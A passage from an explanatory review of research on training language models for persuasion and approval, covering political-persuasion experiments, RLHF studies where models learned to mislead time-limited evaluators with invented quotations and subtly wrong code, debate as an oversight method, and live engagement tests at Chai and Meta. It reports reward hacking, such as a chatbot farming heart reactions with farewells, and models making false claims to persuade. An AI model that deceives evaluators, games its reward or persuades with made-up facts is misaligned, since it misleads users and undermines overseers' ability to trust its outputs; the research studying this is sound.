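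AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the study, suggests that a model making more claims may run out of reliable facts and use less reliable ones. The results of the prompt about evidence fit this explanation, because the prompt increased both the number of claims and the error rate. The results of selection fit it less well, because selection added only one claim per conversation, which probably would not exhaust a model's knowledge.

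If the by-product explanation is right, a developer who rewards persuasion is not rewarding lying itself. But the reward does not discourage errors either, since a false claim is rewarded as much as an equally persuasive true one. A participant who accepts a false statistic about bus fares is still misinformed, even if a true one would have persuaded her equally well. The developer would have to check accuracy separately, for example by removing candidate responses with doubtful claims before the reward model chooses among them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test such a filter, so how much it would reduce persuasiveness is unknown.

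### The strongest combination, and opinions a month later

To estimate the effect of using every method together, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict persuasiveness from the choice of language model, prompt, post-training and personal information. They picked the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness and looked at how much those participants' opinions had changed. Each prediction came from a version of the statistical model trained without that conversation's result, so that they did not simply pick the participants who happened to change their minds most.

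The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points, enough to move someone from 30 to 56, past the midpoint of the scale. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the average was about one inaccurate claim.

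These figures are for the best combination the study tested. A campaign that optimised its system further might do better, but it would have to find people willing to discuss one political issue with a language model for several minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again after a month. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 points for the first issue they discussed and from 9.0 to 3.8 for the second, so about 36% and 42% of the change remained. This is good evidence that participants were not just giving polite answers at the end of a survey.

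The follow-up also weakens the study's finding that talking to GPT-4o persuades people more than reading a message it wrote. Reading a 200-word message moved opinions by 6.1 points immediately afterwards, nearly three points less than a conversation did. A month later, the effect was 3.0 points for the message and 3.2 for the conversation, although the estimate for the message is imprecise. The researchers did this follow-up before they had built the reward model, so they do not know whether the gains from selection last.

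### Training in successive stages

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested the effects of changing a model's weights in three successive steps. The last step was a form of preference training, which Hackenburg and colleagues had not tried.

Dalmiere and colleagues began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer had modified to refuse requests much less often. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it to reproduce articles from conspiracy websites, a step they call misalignment. They then trained it on arguments from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had rated a claim before and after reading an argument for it.

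The final step used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's ratings much more than the other. The method, Identity Preference Optimization, measures how far training has favoured the winning argument:

gap = ln(new probability of winner / old) − ln(new probability of loser / old)

loss = (gap − 1/(2τ))²

The setting τ determines the target size of the gap. At τ = 0.5, the loss is zero when the gap is 1, which means training has multiplied the ratio of the winning argument's probability to the losing argument's by about 2.72. A larger gap increases the loss, so the method does not keep widening it.

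Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, helped to choose the training settings, but it judged only whether the outputs were coherent. To measure persuasiveness, the researchers recruited 835 people in the United States and assigned them at random to five groups. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and gave their opinion before and after each text. One group read neutral texts. The other four read texts tailored to the reader's age, politics and values, written by GPT-4 or by the Llama model after one, two or all three steps.

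| Texts | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama, conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama, plus training on arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama, plus training on preferences | 0.185 |

These figures are on the study's own rating scale, so they cannot be compared with Hackenburg and colleagues' percentage points. Training on arguments clearly made the texts more persuasive than conspiracy training alone, by a modest 0.30 standard deviations. Training on preferences added almost nothing, but the study was too small to rule out a useful gain. A simple calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a plausible range for its effect, from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.06. The previous training step had added 0.076.

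It is unclear whether misalignment made the model more persuasive. Opinions moved 0.046 further after the conspiracy-trained model's texts than after the neutral ones. That difference is about twice its standard error, which would be borderline evidence even if Dalmiere and colleagues had planned the comparison. More importantly, no group read texts written by the Llama model without the conspiracy training. A model that argues for a position and knows the reader's politics might well be more persuasive than a neutral text even if it isn't misaligned.

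Training on arguments worked for Dalmiere and colleagues, while Hackenburg and colleagues gained nothing reliable from imitation. Their very different starting points may explain this. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a conversation and follow instructions to persuade, while Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so it had more to gain from examples of ordinary argument. Dalmiere and colleagues also changed the training instructions between the steps, from giving a truthful opinion to making a text more persuasive, so the model may partly have learned what its task was.

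The result for GPT-4 is harder to explain. The model was told to persuade and given information about the reader, but its texts moved opinions no further than neutral ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a single message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions by six to seven points compared with a control group. The two groups of researchers studied different issues, countries and models, and Dalmiere and colleagues' participants may have grown tired from reading ten texts in a row.

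Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their plan in advance, and they measured opinions only immediately after each text. In a further analysis that accounts for people's initial opinions, GPT-4 is well ahead of the neutral texts for a typical participant, although the two averages are almost identical. This inconsistency makes that analysis unreliable. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not check the texts for accuracy, so their results do not show whether the model became more persuasive by arguing better or by making up more claims.

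## Experiments with human judges: convincing answers, right and wrong

Political positions have no answer key, so Hackenburg and colleagues could count a model's false claims but could not say whether participants ended up right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They reported that training on approximations of human approval made two small models, with about seven billion weights each, better at getting people to accept wrong answers. Critics later found serious faults in part of the experiment. Other researchers have found that when two models argue against each other, their persuasive skill can help judges reach the right answer.

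### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards:

- R* is true correctness, which experts could establish if they had unlimited time.
- R_human is the verdict of a person who judges the answer in limited time.
- R_train is a cheap automatic substitute for that verdict, usually a reward model, and is the only reward that training raises directly.

When the washing-machine assistant tells a customer that her pump has failed, R* depends on whether the pump has really failed, R_human on whether she believes it has, and R_train on whether the reward model predicts that she will believe it.

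A model can raise R_train without fooling anyone. One earlier model, trained to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality, wrote summaries that people could barely read. Developers can easily spot this kind of failure. Wen and colleagues looked for a worse kind, in which R_train and R_human both rise but R* does not. A company that tests its models with human evaluators would then see an improvement that isn't real. Wen and colleagues call this "unintended sophistry" because the developer never asked the model to mislead anyone.

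### The two tasks

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The questions came from a public collection called QuALITY, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

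Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a task-specific reward model built from 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, and once with a general reward model built from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they gave a program full marks if it passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule after seeing that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

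The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 engineering and computer-science students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

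### More approval, but no more correct answers

Approval rose in all three training runs, but correctness barely changed. The table gives the rise in approval in percentage points and the other figures as percentages before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
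| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 41% of these wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Their overall error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

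Those evaluators also seem to have become worse at recognising right answers. Their approval rate rose by only 6.0 points while their error rate rose by 15.6, which is possible only if they rejected more of the correct answers. If about half the answers were correct throughout, the share of correct answers they accepted fell by roughly ten points.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators did not try less hard either. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

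Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. These models gave more correct answers than the models trained on the substitutes, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### How wrong answers became convincing

The reading model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. Training made the inventions more convincing. When asked about the effects of moving money to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations about billions of dollars in economic gains, and an evaluator accepted the answer, citing the statistics as a reason. The model also picked real sentences from the passage that appeared to support a wrong answer, which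 could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, but its arguments became more consistent after training.

In programming, the trained model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of an evaluator's own tests, which usually numbered three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. The evaluator's first test showed that the untrained model's program was wrong, but the evaluator approved the trained model's program. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

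Wen and colleagues tried to catch the incorrect programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for approval.

### The time limits and the programming reward

The evaluators had three minutes, too little time to read passages that would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed. They had to rely partly on the model's argument, and with more time they would probably have caught some of the invented quotations. But the limit was the same before and after the model's training, so it cannot by itself explain why the evaluators did worse afterwards. Real feedback can be even more hurried. Wen and colleagues give the example of anonymous users comparing models online for one minute. Their results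 apply best to judges who have little time, and may not hold for experts who check every claim.

The programming reward is easier to criticise, because Wen and colleagues wrote the rule themselves. It gives full marks to a program that handles two easy cases and fails every hard one, and the model unsurprisingly learned to write such programs. They defend the rule as a good imitation of their evaluators. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

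They also suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests, which it never saw in training. A simpler explanation is that easy tests resemble one another, so a program that passes two of them will often pass a few more.

### Missing stories in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this study, but found a more basic problem in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that neither reward model for the reading task received the story. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so the score could reflect how plausible the argument sounded but not whether the story supported it. Correct answers therefore did not reliably receive higher rewards, and under the covariance condition from the theory, training would not make them more common.

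The reading model also lacked information, because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it classified 86–88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

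Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the reading model and the general reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but removed the stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

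Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators cannot check long texts either. That may be true of some annotators, but this defence weakens the paper's claim to have studied standard practice, because most developers would treat a reward model that cannot check any answer as a mistake to fix. The main text also never mentions that the stories were shortened.

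The critique is also incomplete. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training runs and none of the tests with people. They looked for cases where reward rises while accuracy falls, so they would miss a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays the same. They found milder faults in the programming task. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

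Even if the critique is right, people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the critique removes most of the reason to expect an effect this large from well-run training on annotators' judgements. The critics still agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' reactions has already caused problems in real products.

### Two models on opposite sides

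Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is one way to help a judge who cannot check an answer. Two models defend different answers, and the judge decides between them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on difficult QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those quotations.

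For comparison, Khan and colleagues used consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. It could write up to 300 words per round, so judges read about the same amount of text as in a debate. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the arguments, with best-of-16 selection. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

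| Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges in consultancy did badly mainly when the consultant defended the wrong answer. In debate, the most common reason for judges' mistakes was that the debater defending the correct answer argued weakly, often by choosing poor quotations.

Khan and colleagues then used several language models and different amounts of selection to produce more and less persuasive speakers, with language models as the judges. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. They became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because selection improved the case for wrong answers more than the case for right ones. The study shows that people judge better after a debate than after a consultancy, but since these tests had no human judges, it does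 not show that people judge better as debaters become more persuasive.

### Training a model to win debates

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama-3-8B on debates against itself rather than relying on selection alone. No people judged these debates; the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts.

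At each turn, the model wrote two possible speeches for the same side, and the software continued the debate from each one. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. The Bradley-Terry formula then turned the two rewards into a target preference:

target preference for speech A = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (c_A − c_B)))

Here c_A and c_B are the judge's final confidence after each speech. If speech A leads to 70% confidence and speech B to 50%, the target is about 80%. Training adjusts the weights so that the model favours A over B to that degree, relative to its starting version. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

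Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant in a similar way, it persuaded the judge in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely statistically significant, and its second speech mostly repeated the quotations from its first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the speeches, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For the consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the habits of one particular judge.

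### Why an opponent can help

Suppose an argument for a true answer scores 1 for persuasiveness, an argument for a false one scores 0, and rhetorical skill adds the same number of points to either. A judge hears one speaker, who is right half the time, and accepts the answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Without added skill, she accepts 73% of true answers and 50% of false ones, so her verdict is correct 62% of the time. If skill adds three points, she accepts 98% of true answers and 95% of false ones, and her accuracy falls to 51%.

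In a debate between equally skilled speakers, the three extra points cancel out, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the judge picks the true answer 73% of the time, however skilled they are.

Having equally skilled debaters only keeps judges' accuracy from falling. For accuracy to rise, the correct answer's advantage has to grow, for example because better debaters find more of the evidence and most of it supports that answer. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, debaters that were more persuasive overall gained more from defending the correct answer.

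A lone speaker may be no more persuasive when telling the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of an answer, models persuaded them of true and false claims equally well. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth.

In a debate, the opponent's rebuttals may help the judge less than the chance to compare two cases. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches from two consultants who had not read each other's arguments. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% after a debate and 68% with a single consultant.

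### When debate fails

Debate helps only if the judge can tell good evidence from bad. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct. When debaters have no private information, the benefit is less reliable, and several earlier studies found little or none.

Training can also teach a debater to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems. It was much stronger than the model Arnesen and colleagues had trained. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate training, the model being trained also played a critic who attacked the solution and received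 one minus that reward.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to win votes for wrong solutions, so its reward rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%. The critic's effect on how long accuracy lasted is probably more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

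This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They think debate training will normally lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a study by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which training improved the solutions but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

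Recent evidence from human judges is positive but limited. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known science and technology, without training it to debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve after a consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was about nine points higher. Results with language models as judges were mixed. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

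Debate may also become less useful as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four methods for supervising a stronger model. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

### What separates the two sets of results

The results on misleading answers and on debate are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Wen and colleagues' models argued without an opponent, as did Khan and colleagues' consultants, and in both studies optimisation made wrong answers more convincing. The political models that became less accurate under selection also had no opponent. Wen and colleagues built their task-specific reward model from human judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected. But it scored new arguments without an opponent's case or a check on quotations.

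A judge can favour the truth without hearing from an opponent, however. Chandna and colleagues' reward model was given only one side, but training still raised accuracy to 72% when the reward model also had the story. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did harm when its critiques could be any length, because the judge rewarded something unrelated to the truth. Whether persuasive skill leads to better answers seems to depend mainly on whether the judge has evidence that favours the true answer and can use it.

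None of these experiments trained a debater on the verdicts of human judges, which leaves a gap between the two lines of research. Everyday use of a chat assistant is also closer to consultancy than to debate, because no opponent challenges the reply and the user often has little time to check it.

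## Live products: tests on clicks, reactions and retention

Unlike paid judges in an experiment, users of a real product can ignore a reply, close the app or never come back, and companies can record these reactions from millions of people. Researchers at two companies, Chai and Meta, have published live tests of models that they optimised on such reactions. In each test, the optimisation changed what users did. The researchers collected far less evidence on whether the models became less truthful or worse for users.

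### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Chai runs an app in which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers made Chai's chatbot more engaging. They used GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and first trained it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. A small reward model then picked one of four candidate replies to each user message, a method called best-of-k selection.

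Irvine and colleagues trained the reward model on Chai's records of 50 million partial conversations and tried several signals of a good reply. One signal was whether the user kept talking, and another was whether the user avoided pressing the button for a different reply. They also tried star ratings, but 84% of these were the maximum four stars, and selecting for four-star replies barely lengthened conversations.

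They then gave separate groups of new users different versions of the chatbot for 30 days. The table compares three of these versions to the same chatbot without selection.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

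The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The researchers do not explain why, but people also write again to correct a confusing reply or complain about it, which may lengthen a conversation without making them want to return. In the abstract, the researchers report that conversations became up to 70% longer and that this "translates to" over 30% more retention. This obscures the difference between versions, because the one with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

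These are relative gains, and Irvine and colleagues do not give the underlying retention rate. If 10 in 100 users of the ordinary chatbot were still active on day 30, a 30% gain would mean 13 in 100. The estimates have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so it is unclear which of the two best versions retained more users.

Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold larger reward model added only 5. Choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but it also cost more and could slow the replies. Conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers delayed replies by one second, so conversation length depends partly on factors other than what the chatbot writes.

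Irvine and colleagues did not measure accuracy, deception or users' welfare. Accuracy matters less for a fictional character than for an adviser, but omitting welfare is a serious gap for an app that offers artificial friends. Their measure of conversation length also leaves out every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few extremely long ones would have made the average unstable. On one day in October 2022, about one conversation in a thousand had more than 5,000 messages. The exclusion is statistically sound, but it leaves out the people most likely to be using the app too much.

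The work is an early preprint on a model that is now very old, and some results still have a placeholder "X" instead of a number. The main finding is still plausible, because it comes from large live tests and the method is simple. A company could raise retention substantially by choosing among replies that its chatbot would have written anyway.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta went further and changed the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training signal based on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to replies. Only about one reply in a thousand receives one.

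Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them came back more often. Users whose share of replies marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. People who like the chatbot from the start may both give hearts and come back, so this does not show that earning more hearts would make people return.

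The reward model was a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, trained on a million replies. The researchers increased the share of replies with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough examples of them. It scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

They next checked whether the reward model could forecast the effect of a new chatbot. For ten past updates to Meta AI, they compared the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts during live tests. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten updates the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.80 and 0.99. Even a correlation of 0.80 would help a company decide which model to release.

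However, Meta had not trained any of those ten models to earn hearts, so the forecast may be less reliable for models it does train that way.

### What happened when hearts counted for more

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a reward model for helpfulness and 0.3 to another for safety. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. In each round, the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, and the training program updated the chatbot's parameters using the highest-scoring reply, with a penalty for drift.

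Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the live results with offline tests.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
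| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version earned 28% more hearts than the baseline, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The moderate version earned 9.7% more, but this gain is less certain because its range runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. Both ranges should be somewhat wider, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

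After training, the aggressive version used "bye" nearly four times as often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot answered each message with another farewell. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through a loophole. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

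*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) offers a way to understand this mistake. It separates a user's preference, which nobody observes, from the decision to give feedback. In simplified form:

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user gives a heart, if they like it)

Suppose users like 90% of the replies that correctly explain a tax form, but give a heart to only one in 1,000 of the replies they like. They like 60% of farewells and give a heart to one in 100 of those. Farewells then receive 6 hearts per 1,000 replies and tax explanations receive 0.9, even though users like the explanations more often. The scores of a reward model trained on hearts therefore reflect when people give hearts as well as what they like.

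Most of the other changes were in tone. The trained chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users may be most vulnerable to flattery in these conversations, but Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or ask whether users were better off.

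The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. If the Bradley-Terry formula applies to these averages, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 in score means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply in about 56% of comparisons. This noticeable loss does not fit the introduction's claim that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

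### Why hearts need other checks

Meta's reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for improving tone and style. The model also tended to penalise justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Removing unsafe examples from the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers kept them and relied on the separate safety reward.

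For the same reasons, they recommend using the score to approve new models only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, safety and instruction following. Their live test did not measure factual accuracy or deception. They also did not report retention, although they chose hearts partly because of their link with retention.

Another weakness of a weighted sum is that enough hearts can make up for a less helpful reply. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell would then earn a reward at the natural end of a conversation but not after a greeting. They did not test this, and it would work only as well as the helpfulness model, which could still give a high score to a false but convincing answer.

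A signal can encourage a quite specific habit. Chai's first signal rewarded replies that made the user write again, while Meta's heart reactions rewarded replies that closed the conversation. Training on both signals might cancel out the unwanted farewells, but both could still favour flattery.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta also trained a model to write advertisements. Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's own text, and the advertiser can run up to five versions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model for this tool. Its feedback signal is the click-through rate, the share of an advertisement's views that lead to a click.

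A click depends on the picture and the audience as well as the words. To isolate the effect of the words, the researchers used past advertisements for which people had written several versions that differed only in their text. They built about seven million pairs of texts and counted the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. Each text had at least 2,000 views, so its rating reflected the responses of far more people than a single annotator's judgement would.

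The reward model predicted the winner in about 57% of pairs not used in its training. This is only a little better than guessing, but some of the errors must come from chance variation in the labels. If two texts each have 2,000 views and their true click-through rates are 3% and 3.15%, the expected numbers of clicks are 60 and 63, and chance alone typically moves each number up or down by about eight. The worse text would come out ahead roughly 40% of the time, so even a reward model that always picked the text with the higher true rate would agree with the labels only about 60% of the time.

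A weak reward model can still be useful if its errors are mostly random. Over many updates, the errors tend to cancel out and the small average preference remains. Errors that always favour the same feature are more dangerous, and one of these was length. The model tended to write longer and longer advertisements, so the researchers added a second penalty:

training reward = reward-model score − λ × drift − α × length

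The drift penalty is the usual one, and α is the number of points deducted for each token. If α were 0.01, an advertisement with 30 extra tokens would need to score 0.3 points higher to offset the deduction.

Jiang and colleagues started from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that already imitated good advertisements, and trained it with reinforcement learning. After a certain point, the reward kept rising but the text became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose an earlier version, they used a small number of human comparisons and a second reward model trained on different data. The second reward model helps because text that exploits an error in the first is less likely to score highly on both.

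### A ten-week test on Facebook

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjusting for differences between advertisers, Jiang and colleagues estimate that AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or about two more clicks per thousand views.

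The direction of the effect is reasonably well supported (p = 0.0296), but its size is uncertain. The standard error gives a plausible range from 0.7% to 13%. Without the adjustments, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of about 13%. The adjusted figure is probably better because advertisers' earlier click-through rates varied widely, but the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method.

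The test shows the value of giving advertisers AdLlama, but it does not isolate the persuasiveness of AdLlama's text. Advertisers with the tool created 18.5% more variations, although they did not create more advertisements. Facebook's delivery system favours whichever variation performs best, so part of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from. Advertisers could also edit or ignore the suggestions.

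Jiang and colleagues call the gain a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. But they did not measure purchases, because these are so rare that the data would have been too noisy, and they acknowledge that clicks are only a proxy. An advertisement that exaggerates a discount could attract more clicks without increasing sales.

The AdLlama study also did not measure whether the advertisements' claims were accurate or deceptive, or whether people who clicked were satisfied with what they found. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran and might have removed false claims about their products, although they could also benefit from flattering ones. False claims were rare in El and Zou's simulated sales task and explained little of the gain, but nobody has published comparable figures for AdLlama's advertisements.

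AdLlama had only one round of training, on texts written by people. The researchers suggest feeding the results of its own advertisements back into later rounds, so the model could discover styles that human writers had not tried. That would increase the possible gain, but it would also give the model more opportunity to exploit errors in the signal.

### Learning from posts that already exist

A company can also learn from how audiences respond to other companies' posts. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) collected tweets by businesses and formed 1.57 million pairs. In most pairs, the two tweets came from the same account within 45 days and had similar meanings, but one received more likes. These pairs act as a natural experiment, because the account and the message stay nearly constant while the wording or the picture changes.

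The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion weights, to turn the less popular tweet in a pair into the more popular one. They also trained it to predict likes and to write tweets for a given level of popularity. For another version, they added synthetic data in which Vicuna explained why one tweet in a pair had done better.

Training made the model much better at recognising popular tweets. It picked the more popular tweet in a pair about 77–81% of the time, compared with 60–62% for GPT-4o given ten examples. Jiang and colleagues' reward model scored 57%, but the tasks are not equally difficult, because Singh and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in likes.

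The evidence that the model wrote better tweets is weaker. The researchers relied mainly on another version of Vicuna to judge the rewritten tweets, rather than posting them and counting likes. On their rating scale, the best trained model scored 1,304 and GPT-4o scored 1,251, which implies that the trained model would win about 58% of contests between them. The judge and the writer started from the same model and were trained on much of the same data, so they may make the same errors in predicting what people like.

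The abstract also reverses one result. It reports that GPT-4o loses to the best human persuader only 36% of the time, but according to the ratings and the main text, GPT-4o loses about 64% of the time and wins about 36%.

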